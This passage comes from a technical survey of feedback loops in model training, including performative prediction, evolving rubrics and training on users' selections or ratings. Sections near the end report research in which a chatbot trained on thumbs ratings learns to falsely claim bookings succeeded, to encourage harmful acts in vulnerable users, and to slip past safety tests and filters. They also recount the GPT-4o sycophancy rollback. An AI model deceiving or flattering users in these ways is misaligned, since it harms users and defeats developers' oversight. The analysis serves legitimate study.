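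Updating the reward model clearly prevented the collapse. However, Cooper beat Math-Verify alone by only half a point, so the reference answers could provide most of the gain over the untrained model without any reward model. The method also never trains the reward model on the policy's own overrated answers as negative examples. Math-Verify rejects too many correct solutions for its rejections to be safe labels, so Hong and colleagues create the negatives by rewriting.

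### Scoring criteria that change with the policy

Writing, advice and conversation usually have no reference answer. Developers often score such text with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a judge model applies. As the policy improves, a fixed rubric may give all the policy's answers nearly the same score. Common reinforcement learning methods update the policy using differences in score between answers to the same prompt, so a group of answers with equal scores has no effect on the policy.

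Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, first measured this failure in EvoLM, an existing method that alternates between fixed periods of policy training and rubric training. All answers within a group had identical scores in 27% to 32% of groups through step 800, and in 44% of groups at step 1,000.

Their own method, RACE, trains one Qwen3-8B model to write both answers and rubrics, while a frozen Qwen3-1.7B model does the scoring. It sorts groups of answers as follows:

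- Groups with clearly different scores train the policy.
- Groups with similar scores and nearly identical answers are skipped.
- Groups with similar scores but varied answers go into a pool for training the rubrics.

RACE switches to rubric training when answers keep getting high, nearly equal scores, and returns to policy training when the rubrics stop improving. For each prompt in the pool, it takes the answers that the old rubric scored highest and lowest, and rewards a new rubric for separating them in the same direction. If the old scores were 0.80 and 0.78, a new rubric that gives those answers 0.9 and 0.6 earns the maximum reward of 1, and one that reverses those scores earns −1.

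This restores differences between scores without testing whether the old order was right. If every answer in the group had the same score, a fixed tie-breaking rule determines which one counts as "better", so that choice may have nothing to do with quality.

Even so, RACE's final rubrics did better than EvoLM's on tests with independent labels. They averaged 49.2 on RewardBench2, compared with 46.0 for EvoLM's, and also scored higher when GPT-5.4 replaced the small judge. Across eight benchmarks, RACE's policy averaged 73.0% and EvoLM's 71.3%. RACE's average fell to 70.8% when Chen and colleagues trained the policy on all groups, and to 71.3% when they fixed the length of each period, so the gain depended on both selecting groups and varying the period length.

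A better rubric may not help if the scoring method is at fault. A judge might give a high overall score to an essay with invented statistics even after a developer adds a criterion about evidence. A separate penalty would lower the score directly. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore allows the criteria, the scoring methods and the rules for combining scores to change during training. Every five policy updates, a designer agent looks for a failure in recent answers and their scores, then proposes several repairs. EvoRS scores the same recent answers with the current system and with each proposal, and adopts a proposal only if it corrects the failure while preserving useful scores elsewhere.

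With Qwen3-4B as the policy and a 27-billion-parameter model as the scorer, average results from three judge models were:

| Reward system | Writing | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| Fixed rubric for each task | 56.3 | 59.9 |
| Only the criteria change | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| EvoRS's final system, fixed from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 |

The fourth row shows that using EvoRS's final reward system from the first step left roleplay slightly worse than before training. A reward system that suits the last policy can therefore work poorly for the first one. Known reward-hacking patterns appeared in 5.3% of EvoRS's roleplay answers, compared with 6.1% before training and 7.4% with the fixed rubric. The differences on writing tasks were much smaller, and Li and colleagues tested no other kinds of task.

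### How much information comes from outside

These methods cannot be ranked by their benchmark scores because the models and tasks differ. It is more useful to compare what outside input each loop receives after training begins and which errors the loop leaves uncorrected.

| Loop | New information from outside | Error that can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding, own majority vote | none | a wrong favourite answer |
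| Mutual-Taught | none after the first reward model | a flaw in the first reward model |
| Co-RL | another model's votes | a shared error, or a confident one |
| RACE | a frozen judge's scores | a weakness of the judge |
| EvoRS | a larger model's scores and a designer's repairs | a flaw that both miss |
| Cooper | reference answers | bad reasoning with the right final answer |
| Iterated RLHF | new human comparisons | a mistake that people make too |

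Another model adds information only where its errors differ from the policy's. A frozen judge can keep scoring new answers, but the policy can exploit its unchanging weaknesses, as with any fixed reward model. Where reference answers exist, they are the most reliable check in the table because they don't change with the policy. Open-ended questions don't have them, so developers have to rely on other models or on people.

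The amount of outside information needed depends on how confident the model is in its error. In the example about South Africa's president, suppose an outside check adds a bonus h to the reward for "Cyril Ramaphosa" in every round. With λ = 1, the log-odds of this answer against "Jacob Zuma" follow

new log-odds = h + 2 · (current log-odds).

The log-odds of the correct answer against the error start at ln(0.3/0.5), or −0.51. With a bonus of h = 0.6, they rise to −0.42, −0.24 and then 0.11, so the correct answer becomes more likely than the error. With h = 0.5, they fall to −0.52, −0.54 and −0.59, so the error's lead grows despite the bonus. If the developer adds the check only after one round of pure self-rewarding, the log-odds are already −1.02, and the bonus has to be twice as large for the correct answer to overtake the error.

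## Retraining when the data respond to the model

A traffic forecast changes which roads drivers take, so the next forecasting model is trained on traffic that the last one helped to produce. Perdomo and colleagues describe this response with a distribution map D, which gives, for each model θ, the distribution D(θ) of the data that would result from deploying it. The map never changes, so deploying the same model twice gives the same distribution. Developers usually don't know the map and can observe D(θ) only by deploying θ.

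Repeated retraining, which the literature calls repeated risk minimization, fits each model to the data that the previous one brought about:

θ(next) = the model with the lowest average loss on D(θ).

A performatively stable model is a fixed point of this retraining step, while a performatively optimal model has the lowest average loss when each model is evaluated on the data that result from deploying it.

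### A stable forecast that is not the best one

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to separate the two ideas. A feature x is either 1 or −1, and the model forecasts heads with probability 1/2 + θx. The true probability is 1/2 + μx + εθx, where μ is the signal in the feature and ε measures how strongly the forecast pulls the outcome towards itself. Under squared loss, the best fit is the true probability for the current coin, so retraining sets

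θ(next) = μ + εθ.

With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, θ goes from 0 to 0.1, 0.125 and 0.131, and approaches the stable value 0.1/0.75, or about 0.133. But a model's average loss on its own data is

0.25 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²,

which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

| Model | θ | Forecast of heads when x = 1 | True probability | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.133 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.2322 |
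| Optimal | 0.200 | 70.0% | 65.0% | 0.2300 |

The stable model's forecasts match the chance of heads for the coin it produces. The optimal model overstates the chance of heads by five percentage points, but its more extreme forecasts make the coin more predictable, which lowers the loss by more than the overstatement raises it. The model is "optimal" only in terms of the chosen loss. If heads stood for a loan default, the optimal model would make one group more likely to default simply because extreme outcomes are easier to predict.

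The example about detail in iterated RLHF had the same structure, since retraining settled on a policy that was stable but not the best.

### When retraining converges

The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues depends on three constants:

- The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move when the model changes. The distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) must be at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. They use the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other.
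- The strong convexity γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards as the model changes.
- The smoothness L limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes when the model or a data point moves.

If ε < γ/L, retraining is a contraction with factor εL/γ, so it converges to the same stable model from any starting point. In the scalar loop x(next) = 1 + c·x, squared loss gives γ = L and the sensitivity ε is |c|, so the condition becomes |c| < 1.

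To see why, take two deployed models, θ and θ′, and let G and G′ be the models that retraining fits to their data. When G and G′ lie inside the allowed range of parameters, the proof goes as follows:

1. The average gradient on D(θ) is zero at G. Because of strong convexity, its size at G′ is at least γ times the distance between G and G′.
2. The average gradient on D(θ′) is zero at G′. At G′, the gradients on the two distributions therefore differ by at least the same amount.
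3. The data differ by at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′, and smoothness turns this into a difference in gradients of at most εL times that distance.

Together, these bounds imply that the distance between G and G′ is at most εL/γ times the distance between θ and θ′. Banach's theorem then gives convergence. With a finite sample in each round, retraining ends up near the stable model instead of exactly at it. The proof for this case requires ε < γ/(2L) and a sample size that grows exponentially with the dimension of the data.

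Retraining can fail if any of the conditions is not met. In the alternating example, where the outcome flips from 1 to 0 once the forecast reaches one half, a tiny change in the forecast can move the outcome by a full unit, so no finite ε bounds the response. The retrained forecast alternates forever, with a squared loss of 1 each time, although a constant forecast of one half would have a loss of only 0.25. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, point out that such jumps arise whenever people act on a threshold, as when doctors treat patients whose predicted risk exceeds a fixed level.

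If the loss has no curvature, retraining can fail to converge even when the model only weakly influences the data. Suppose θ lies between −1 and 1, deploying θ produces data y = εθ, and the loss is L·y·θ. Retraining gives −1 after any positive θ and 1 after any negative θ, so it alternates between the two however small ε is. Adding (γ/2)·θ² to the loss changes the update to θ(next) = −(εL/γ)·θ, as long as this stays within the allowed range, and retraining converges to 0 if γ > εL.

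Perdomo and colleagues also bound the distance between a stable model and an optimal one by 2Kε/γ, where K limits how fast the loss changes with the data, so the two are close when the model has little influence on the data. But even under the convergence condition, a model's loss on its own data can be a concave function of θ, so searching for a point with zero slope could lead to the worst model instead of the best.

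### Strong feedback and a stable signal

On many platforms, a model's influence is large. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers a site that predicts how long visitors will watch each video and gives the highest-rated videos the most prominent places. Suppose average watch time, measured relative to a typical video, is

s(x) + b·f(x),

where f(x) is the deployed prediction for video x. The signal s(x) is the part that doesn't depend on the model, such as the video's quality, and b is the strength of the feedback. If retraining minimises squared error plus a penalty δ·f(x)², then

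f(next) = (s + b·f)/(1 + δ).

For s = 0.2, b = 1.5 and no penalty, successive predictions are 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.95 and 1.625, and they keep growing without limit. With a penalty of δ = 1, they are 0, 0.1, 0.175 and 0.231, and they approach 0.4. In general, retraining converges when |b| < 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty makes it converge however strong the feedback is.

The penalty changes what the loop converges to. The table applies b = 1.5 and δ = 1 to three videos.

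| Signal | Prediction with penalty, at the limit | Watch time it brings about | Stable prediction without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

With the penalty, the videos end up in the right order, but each prediction is only half the watch time that results from it. Without a penalty, the stable predictions are accurate but have the opposite sign to the signal. For example, a forecast of −0.4 for the best video reduces its exposure enough to make its watch time −0.4. Retraining without a penalty moves away from this point, but a developer who found it another way and checked only its accuracy would accept a reversed ranking.

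If only the order matters, the platform can instead rescale all predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proves that the predictions then approach the signal in direction for any positive b, unless they start exactly opposite to it. The tangent of half the angle between them shrinks by a factor of at most b/(a + b) per round, where a is the size of the signal. With a = 0.2 and b = 1.5, an initial angle of 90 degrees falls below 32 degrees after ten rounds and below 9 after twenty.

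The assumption that feedback is equally strong for every item matters, because without it retraining can rank a worse item above a better one. Suppose a good video has a signal of 0.2 and feedback of 0.5, while a worse one has a signal of 0.1 and feedback of 1.5, perhaps because its topic benefits more from prominence. With δ = 1, their predictions converge to 0.2/1.5 ≈ 0.13 and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the worse video ranks higher. Hardt covers this case and acknowledges that the limit need not point in the signal's direction.

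The result also assumes that the response is linear in the prediction, that the signal is the same in every round, and that each fit is exact with unlimited data. With cross-entropy loss, the linear response can apply to log-odds instead of averages. Deployment may change how often each item appears, but it must never remove an item.

### Reusing old data and mixing models

Ordinary retraining discards the data from earlier models. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) instead fit each model to an average of the datasets that recent models brought about. This helps in the scalar loop with c = −1, which otherwise alternates between 0 and 1. If each new value responds to the average of the last two, the sequence 0, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.625, 0.5625, ... converges to 0.5.

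A ratio similar to εL/γ, defined for predictions instead of parameters, measures the strength of the response. Ordinary retraining is certain to converge only if this ratio is below 1. Averaging two datasets raises the threshold to 2/√3, or about 1.155, under an extra condition on how the data shift. In a credit-scoring simulation where rejected applicants could change some of their details, using two datasets instead of one nearly halved the early change in loss after each deployment. Longer histories helped less and less, while memory and computing time grew in proportion to their length.

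In the scalar loop, however, averaging two datasets widens the range of c for which the loop converges only on the negative side, from between −1 and 1 to between −2 and 1. Averaging stops overshooting, but when c is above 1 the outcomes reinforce the model, and no weighting of past datasets makes the loop approach its fixed point. This raises a doubt about the general proof, which relies on the changes from round to round getting smaller. Suppose an event has probability 1/2 + 1.1·(forecast − 1/2) for forecasts very close to one half. This case meets the relaxed condition, but with averaging the forecast's distance from one half still grows by about 7% each round, until the forecast reaches the end of its allowed range.

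Keeping old data can also slow retraining. Hardt studies language models that train on equal amounts of real text and text from earlier models. The error halves each round if training uses only new data, but it falls roughly in proportion to 1/√t after t rounds if training also includes all the earlier data, because old generated text makes up so much of the total.

Farina and Perdomo instead choose a model at random for each use. A mixture of models is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces. The alternating example has no single stable model, but a mixture that forecasts 0.5 half the time and 0.499 half the time produces equal numbers of zeros and ones. Its average loss is 0.2505, while the best single forecast for the same data, 0.5, has a loss of 0.25. The mixture is therefore stable to within 0.0005.

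An algorithm can provably find such a mixture for any distribution map if the loss is convex. For a model with d parameters, it needs about d·log(1/tolerance) deployments, ignoring smaller factors. Making the tolerance a thousand times smaller adds only about 7d deployments, whereas a method whose deployments grow in proportion to 1/tolerance would need a thousand times as many. This matters for a company that collects plenty of data but can release only a few dozen models a year. The reduction is greatest for small models, since a network with a billion parameters would still need billions of deployments under this bound.

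If εL/γ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture found by Farina and Perdomo's algorithm gives a single model that is also approximately stable. For larger ratios, they cite a proof that finding a single stable model can be as hard as solving a class of equilibrium problems with no known efficient general method. A stable mixture is not necessarily the best way to deploy the models, even when it is easy to find.

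### When only accepted cases have labels

A bank learns whether accepted applicants repay their loans, but not whether rejected applicants would have. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that these missing outcomes can mislead retraining even if applicants never respond to the model.

In their example, every loan applicant would repay. A feature x is −1 for 90% of applicants and 1 for the other 10%. The model predicts repayment with probability σ(θx), where θ must lie between 0 and some limit B, and the bank accepts applicants with θx of at least 0. With labels for everyone, the best θ is 0, because a larger value lowers the predicted probability for the 90%. But once θ is above 0, the bank accepts only applicants with x = 1. They all repay, so retraining raises θ to B. If B = 3, the model then gives the rejected applicants a 5% chance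 of repaying, and the bank never collects the data that would correct this estimate because it doesn't lend to them.

Their remedy assigns each rejected applicant a range for the probability of repayment and trains on a smooth upper bound for the loss within that range. If each update differs from full-label retraining by at most κ, and full-label retraining is a contraction with factor q, the models eventually stay within κ/(1 − q) of the stable model. As in the scalar loop, each round multiplies the earlier error by at most q and adds at most κ. This bound doesn't establish that their procedure converges.

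Data on accepted applicants can narrow the ranges if similar people have similar chances of repaying. In a lending simulation with 100,000 observations per round, the average width of the ranges fell to 0.08 over 400 rounds. The robust method ended closer to the stable model than the other methods that lacked full labels. Averaging past datasets, as Khorsandi and colleagues propose, did almost no better than training on accepted applicants alone, because the old data also lacked outcomes for rejected applicants.

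The main simulations assumed that the bank knew how quickly repayment chances change with the features. The bank cannot learn this from data on accepted applicants if its acceptance threshold is fixed. Valdrighi and colleagues also tried estimating it from a small group of applicants accepted at random. A chatbot developer has a similar problem if users rate only the answers that a filter lets through, and could likewise collect labels for a random sample of the blocked answers.

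### From predictions to reward models and policies

In iterated RLHF, the reward model can serve as θ. Deploying it means training a policy on its scores, and D(θ) is the distribution of comparisons between that policy's answers. Wolf and colleagues cite performative prediction as related work on feedback loops, but the convergence conditions for performative prediction are difficult to meet here.

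A neural network's loss isn't convex in its weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids this difficulty by measuring changes in a model's predictions instead of its parameters. The loss must be strongly convex in the predictions and have a bounded gradient. The data must also respond smoothly to the predictions, by a stricter measure than the earth mover's distance, and deploying a model must not change which outcomes are possible. If the response is weak enough, retraining converges to one set of predictions when the functions that the network can represent form a convex set, and reaches a small neighbourhood of a stable model when they don't.

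This brings the theory closer to reward models but does not fully cover them. The curvature of the Bradley–Terry loss in the score gap d is σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), which is 0.25 at a gap of 0, 0.045 at 3 and 0.007 at 5. The curvature therefore stays above a positive minimum only if the gaps are bounded, but when a comparison always goes the same way, minimizing the loss keeps widening the gap.

The sensitivity condition is a greater obstacle because of how sharply the optimised policy can react to a small refit. Suppose the reference policy gives answers A and B equal probability, and a refit changes A's lead in score from −0.1 to 0.1. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives:

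| KL penalty λ | Probability of A before the refit | Probability of A after the refit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 26.9% | 73.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 99.995% |

The probability changes by at most 1/(4λ) per unit of reward, which is 2,500 for λ = 0.0001, the value Wolf and colleagues used in their experiment. Without a penalty, the policy jumps from one answer to the other as the gap crosses zero, just as the outcome jumps in the alternating example. A limited number of training steps normally keeps a policy from reaching this exact optimum, which makes the change less abrupt, but the theorem doesn't cover policies that stop short of it.

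In the example about detail, a full round of refitting and policy training sets y(next) = (4 − y)/λ. This is a contraction only if λ is greater than 1, which is why the full updates diverged at λ = 0.25. With λ = 1.1, the loop converges to y = 1.90 and a true reward of 3.99, close to the maximum of 4. With λ = 10, it converges much faster, but to y = 0.36 and a true reward of 1.32. Setting λ well above 1 to ensure convergence can therefore sacrifice most of the improvement in true reward.

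Applied to iterated RLHF, Hardt's analysis suggests that the feedback strength b is zero if the policy changes which answers people compare but not how they judge them. One exact refit without a penalty then recovers the true reward, up to a constant for each prompt, and later policies don't change the result. This assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can represent any function, and a policy that keeps producing every kind of answer. Overoptimisation arises where these assumptions fail, so the quality and coverage of the comparisons may matter more than the number of rounds.

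Performative reinforcement learning, which Mandal and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the policy instead of the reward model. It covers settings where a deployed policy changes both the rewards and the way the environment responds to actions. A recommender system, for example, can change who uses it and how they behave. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) states that earlier algorithms in this field all retrain towards a stable policy, which Mandal and colleagues had shown can fall short of the optimum by a fixed amount.

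Chen and Huang's algorithm tries slightly different policies, observes how well each does after the environment responds, and moves towards the better ones. They prove that it gets close to the optimal policy in polynomial time if a bonus for varied actions is strong enough relative to the environment's response. The response must also be smooth, and every policy must visit every state often enough. In iterated RLHF, each trial policy would need its own human comparisons and a refitted reward model. The amount of work also grows with the number of states, which for a language model include every partly written answer.

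## Retraining when people's preferences respond to the model

The theory of repeated retraining assumes that people always respond to a given model in the same way. This assumption fails if their tastes change as they use the model. Even if their tastes stay fixed, training a model on people's choices narrows its output.

### Training on the outputs that users select

The image generator Midjourney offers four images for each prompt, and users request a larger version of the one they like. The dataset JourneyDB collects these favourites, and later models can train on them. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyse this kind of loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In each round, the model produces K candidates, a user picks one with probability proportional to exp(reward), and the next model learns to imitate the picks. With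 two candidates, this choice rule is the Bradley–Terry model. No one fits a reward model, and training doesn't use the rejected images.

Suppose a model produces two kinds of image, A and B, and users shown one of each pick A two times in three. If A makes up a share p of the output and K = 2, its share in the next round is

p(next) = p + p(1 − p)/3.

A's share rises from 50% to 58%, 66% and then 74% over the first three rounds, and reaches 98% after ten. B almost disappears, although users would still pick it a third of the time.

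The gain is largest when the output is evenly mixed. Ferbach and colleagues prove more generally that the average of exp(reward) rises in each round by at least a fixed multiple of its variance. Since the reward has an upper limit, the total rise is finite, so the variance shrinks to zero. If the first model gives the highest-reward outputs a positive probability, the loop converges to those outputs alone, in their original proportions.

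As K grows, each round multiplies an output's probability by exp(reward) and rescales, as an RLHF round with λ = 1 does. A platform that retrains only on its users' favourites is therefore in effect running RLHF with a penalty that weakens to λ = 1/t after t rounds.

Adding reference data from outside the loop limits the narrowing. In the example, if the reference data are an even mix of A and B, A settles at 86% when users selected 90% of the training data and at 58% when they selected half. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if the loop starts from the reference distribution, the average of exp(reward) stays above its starting level, so some of the benefit of selection survives.

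Outside data also help when no one selects among the models' outputs. *A Theoretical Perspective* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies models that train on a mixture of real data and their predecessors' output. In its error bound, the part due to drift between generations grows in proportion to the number of generations if there are almost no real data. If real data make up a constant 10% of the mixture, that part never exceeds ten times its value after one generation.

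### Users who select in bad faith

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, study what happens when some of the people selecting outputs want to damage the model. A rival company could, for example, hire people to pick outputs that ordinary users dislike. If the covariance between exp(reward) for ordinary users and exp(reward) for the attackers is zero or positive, the average exp(reward) for ordinary users still rises from round to round. If the covariance is negative, this increase is no longer guaranteed.

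In the two-image example, attackers who always pick B can stop A's progress by making only a quarter of the selections. When the model offers one image of each kind, the overall probability of picking A is then 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5. With a larger share of attackers, B takes over, even though most users prefer A. The attackers have disproportionate influence because ordinary users are inconsistent, picking A only two-thirds of the time.

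Wei and Zhang conclude that adding real data is not a sufficient defence. Their theorem gives only a lower bound on the reward. A negative covariance can push that bound below the level of the real data, but this doesn't prove that the reward itself will fall that far. In the example, it does fall below that level. If attackers make half the selections and half the training data are real images, split evenly between A and B, A settles at 42%. The real data keep B from taking over, but the model still does worse than one trained on real data alone.

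### When preferences follow the model

Wei and colleagues add a second moving part, the users' preferences. They describe each output x by a vector of features f(x) of length 1, and preferences by a vector w of length at most 1. The reward is w·f(x), and users pick a candidate with probability proportional to exp(τ · reward), where τ is the sharpness of their choices. The two updates are

p(next)(x) = (1 − u) · p_ref(x) + u · p(x) · H(x),
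w(next) = (1 − ρ) · w + ρ · (average features of the new model's output).

H(x) is the factor by which selection multiplies the share of x, and p_ref is the reference distribution. The constant ρ is the rate at which preferences drift towards what the model currently produces. If ρ = 0.1, each round moves them a tenth of the way.

Suppose users begin with no preference between A and B, but the model happens to produce A 55% of the time. Assume there are no reference data, each item has its own feature, τ = 5, ρ = 0.1 and K is very large. The preference gap is the reward of A minus the reward of B.

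| Round | Share of A | Preference gap | Chance of picking A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 55% | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 59% | 0.04 | 55% |
| 5 | 70% | 0.09 | 61% |
| 7 | 88% | 0.20 | 74% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 0.41 | 89% |

The first round leaves the model unchanged because users are indifferent, but seeing slightly more of A gives them a mild taste for it. Their choices then shift the model toward A, and the narrower output strengthens that taste. If the model had started at 45% A, the same people would have come to prefer B. In both cases users choose honestly and end up liking what they get.

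An option can be ahead in the model's output or in people's preferences. When the two conflict, which option takes over can depend on how quickly preferences adapt. With τ = 1, suppose the model produces A 70% of the time while the preference gap is 0.3 in favour of B. A takes over if preferences follow the output immediately (ρ = 1), but B takes over if they barely move (ρ = 0.01).

The lock-in theorem of Wei and colleagues covers less than these examples. Its guarantee that an item takes over applies only if the item already makes up more than three quarters of the output and preferences already point close to its features. If the items' features don't overlap, the required share is above seven eighths. The theorem also requires that no other item have the same features, since users would have no reason to pick one over the other.

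### How much reference data is enough

Wei and colleagues prove that the joint update of model and preferences is a contraction, with a single equilibrium, when

u · (L_p + 2L_w) < 1, where L_p = 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τe^(4τ).

L_p limits how strongly selection can magnify a difference between two models, and L_w does the same for a difference in preferences. Both grow very quickly with τ:

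| Sharpness τ | Largest user-selected share the theorem allows |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17% |
| 1 | 0.28% |
| 5 | 0.0000000094% |

At τ = 5, the value in the main experiments, the theorem allows about one user-selected example in 10 billion. The bound is loose even at τ = 0. Users then pick at random, so selection has no effect and any u below 1 gives a contraction.

In the two-item example with τ = 5, the exact threshold is much higher. With reference data split evenly between A and B, there is a single equilibrium as long as u is at most 2/7, or about 29%. With u = 0.5, lock-in is milder but still occurs, and the model ends up producing A either 73% or 27% of the time, depending on the start. The theorem therefore explains why reference data can remove the dependence on the start, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of how much is needed.

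Wei and colleagues tested the loop with an image model trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and frogs. In each round, the model generated 10,000 images, a simulated user selected 5,000 with τ = 5, and the model trained for 1,000 steps. When the user started with a preference for airplanes and training used only the selected images, airplanes rose from about 10% of the output to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the user started with a preference for cats, cats increased instead. When 90% of the training data came from the original dataset, the classes stayed close to uniform whichever preference the user started with.

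The main runs used ρ = 0.01, so after 20 rounds the original preference still had 82% of its weight. Their results can therefore be compared with what the model equation predicts if the taste for airplanes never changes:

| User-selected share u | Airplanes predicted with fixed preferences | Result of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | over 95% |
| 50% | 55% | about 50% |
| 20% | 28% | below 50%, every other class above 8% |
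| 10% | 19% | close to uniform |

This calculation is a much better guide than the contraction bound to how much reference data is needed. It also shows that the main runs mostly demonstrate selection under a nearly fixed preference, a mechanism Ferbach and colleagues had already analysed. The simulated users liked airplanes from the start, so the runs do not show users acquiring a new taste. With ρ = 0.3, preferences first followed the mixed output and weakened, then returned to airplanes as airplanes came to dominate the output. This delayed the lock-in but did not prevent it.

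The speed at which the model changed in these runs is also a poor guide to practice. At τ = 5, an airplane is about 148 times as likely to be picked as an image from another class, so one exact round would raise the share of airplanes from 10% to 94%. The trained model changed much more slowly, presumably because each round used a finite batch and few training steps. Most settings had only one run, although three repeated runs of one setting gave consistent results.

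A developer who wants to protect particular kinds of output can use a simpler guarantee. If an item makes up a share q of the reference data, it makes up at least (1 − u) · q of the training data in every round, however sharply users choose. Wei and colleagues use this minimum to find the cheapest reference data that keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks at 8% or more each. In their mix, reference data made up a third of the training set, and each of the four classes made up about 24% of the reference data. All four stayed above 8%, at a cost of 44,043 units per round. Uniform reference data achieved this at a cost of 65,600 units when they made up 80% of the training set, but failed to keep all four above 8% when they made up 50%.

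With this method, the choice of reference data also steers the outcome, so someone has to decide which kinds of output should have a guaranteed minimum share. The method also assumes that the reference distribution stays fixed. If a platform keeps collecting "real" data from people whose tastes have followed the model, the reference data will drift with those tastes.

### Do people's preferences actually move?

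Wei and colleagues cite three studies of people working with AI as evidence of drift. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) found that writing with an opinionated assistant shifted users' views on the topic. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that AI assistance made different people's content more similar, and Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) found that language models change the tone, vocabulary and meaning of people's writing.

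The first study bears most directly on preferences, because the others concern what people produce, which can change while their tastes stay the same. All three make some response to the model plausible, but Wei and colleagues don't use them to estimate ρ. They assume the values of ρ in their experiments, and they also assume that preferences always move towards the output, although people can tire of seeing the same thing.

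### Training on users' ratings

A model can also gain approval without changing what anyone wants. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, they had the current model talk to the users, then trained the next model with Kahneman–Tversky optimization, which works with single ratings instead of comparisons.

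In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In other settings, it learned to encourage drug use or theft when users wanted approval, and to agree with extreme political views. In three of the four settings, the original model had rarely behaved this way, yet the harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds of training. It also emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

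Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users willing to reward harmful advice. Even when these were 2% of the population, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and gave harmful advice almost only to them. To see why such a small group is enough, suppose harmful advice raises approval among the vulnerable 2% from 50% to 90%, but lowers it among everyone else from 80% to 30%. Giving it to everyone would cut average approval by about 48 points. Giving it only to the 2% would raise the average by 0.8 points, so training would reward it, but a developer watching the average would hardly notice the change.

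Standard tests mostly failed to detect the problem. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original on benchmarks for toxic language and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. Adding safety data to the training improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when safety data made up 75% of the total.

This contrasts with the CIFAR-10 runs, where a large share of outside data kept the output balanced. One likely reason is that the image model had a single output distribution for all users, so reference data diluted every learned tendency equally. A chatbot's answers depend on the conversation, so safety data about other conversations may barely change its behaviour towards a few recognisable users. The reference data therefore have to cover the situations where the feedback fails.

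Filtering the training data worked better, but not reliably. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it classified as harmful. In the booking setting, this stopped the false claims of success, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter often did not flag.

Language models played all the users in these experiments, and Williams and colleagues designed the settings so that harmful answers would earn good ratings. The results therefore show what training does when such ratings exist, but not how common they are. The 2% result makes this limitation less serious, because such ratings can have an effect even when they are rare.

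### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and supported their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company completed the release on 25 April, saw by 27 April that the model was misbehaving, and began a full rollback the next day.

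The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, together with changes involving memory and fresher data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each of these other changes had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated the effects of the changes, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

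The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of feedback. OpenAI's small-scale user tests measured thumbs ratings, direct comparisons and usage, and the results indicated that people liked the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals from users. If training raises a flawed score, the model will tend to pass a test that uses a similar score.

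In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This would help if users came to regret the flattery, but not if they came to like it, because their long-term ratings would then be high too.

### Changed preferences and poor measurements

The booking example is a measurement failure. The user wants a ticket both before and after the conversation, and would withdraw the thumbs-up if they learned that the booking had failed. Showing users the error, or collecting their ratings after the travel date, would correct the target.

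By contrast, in the example where indifferent users come to prefer A, users know what they are choosing, and their ratings accurately report their current tastes. Better measurement would only confirm that they now prefer A. Their earlier and current judgements differ, so a developer must decide which to use.

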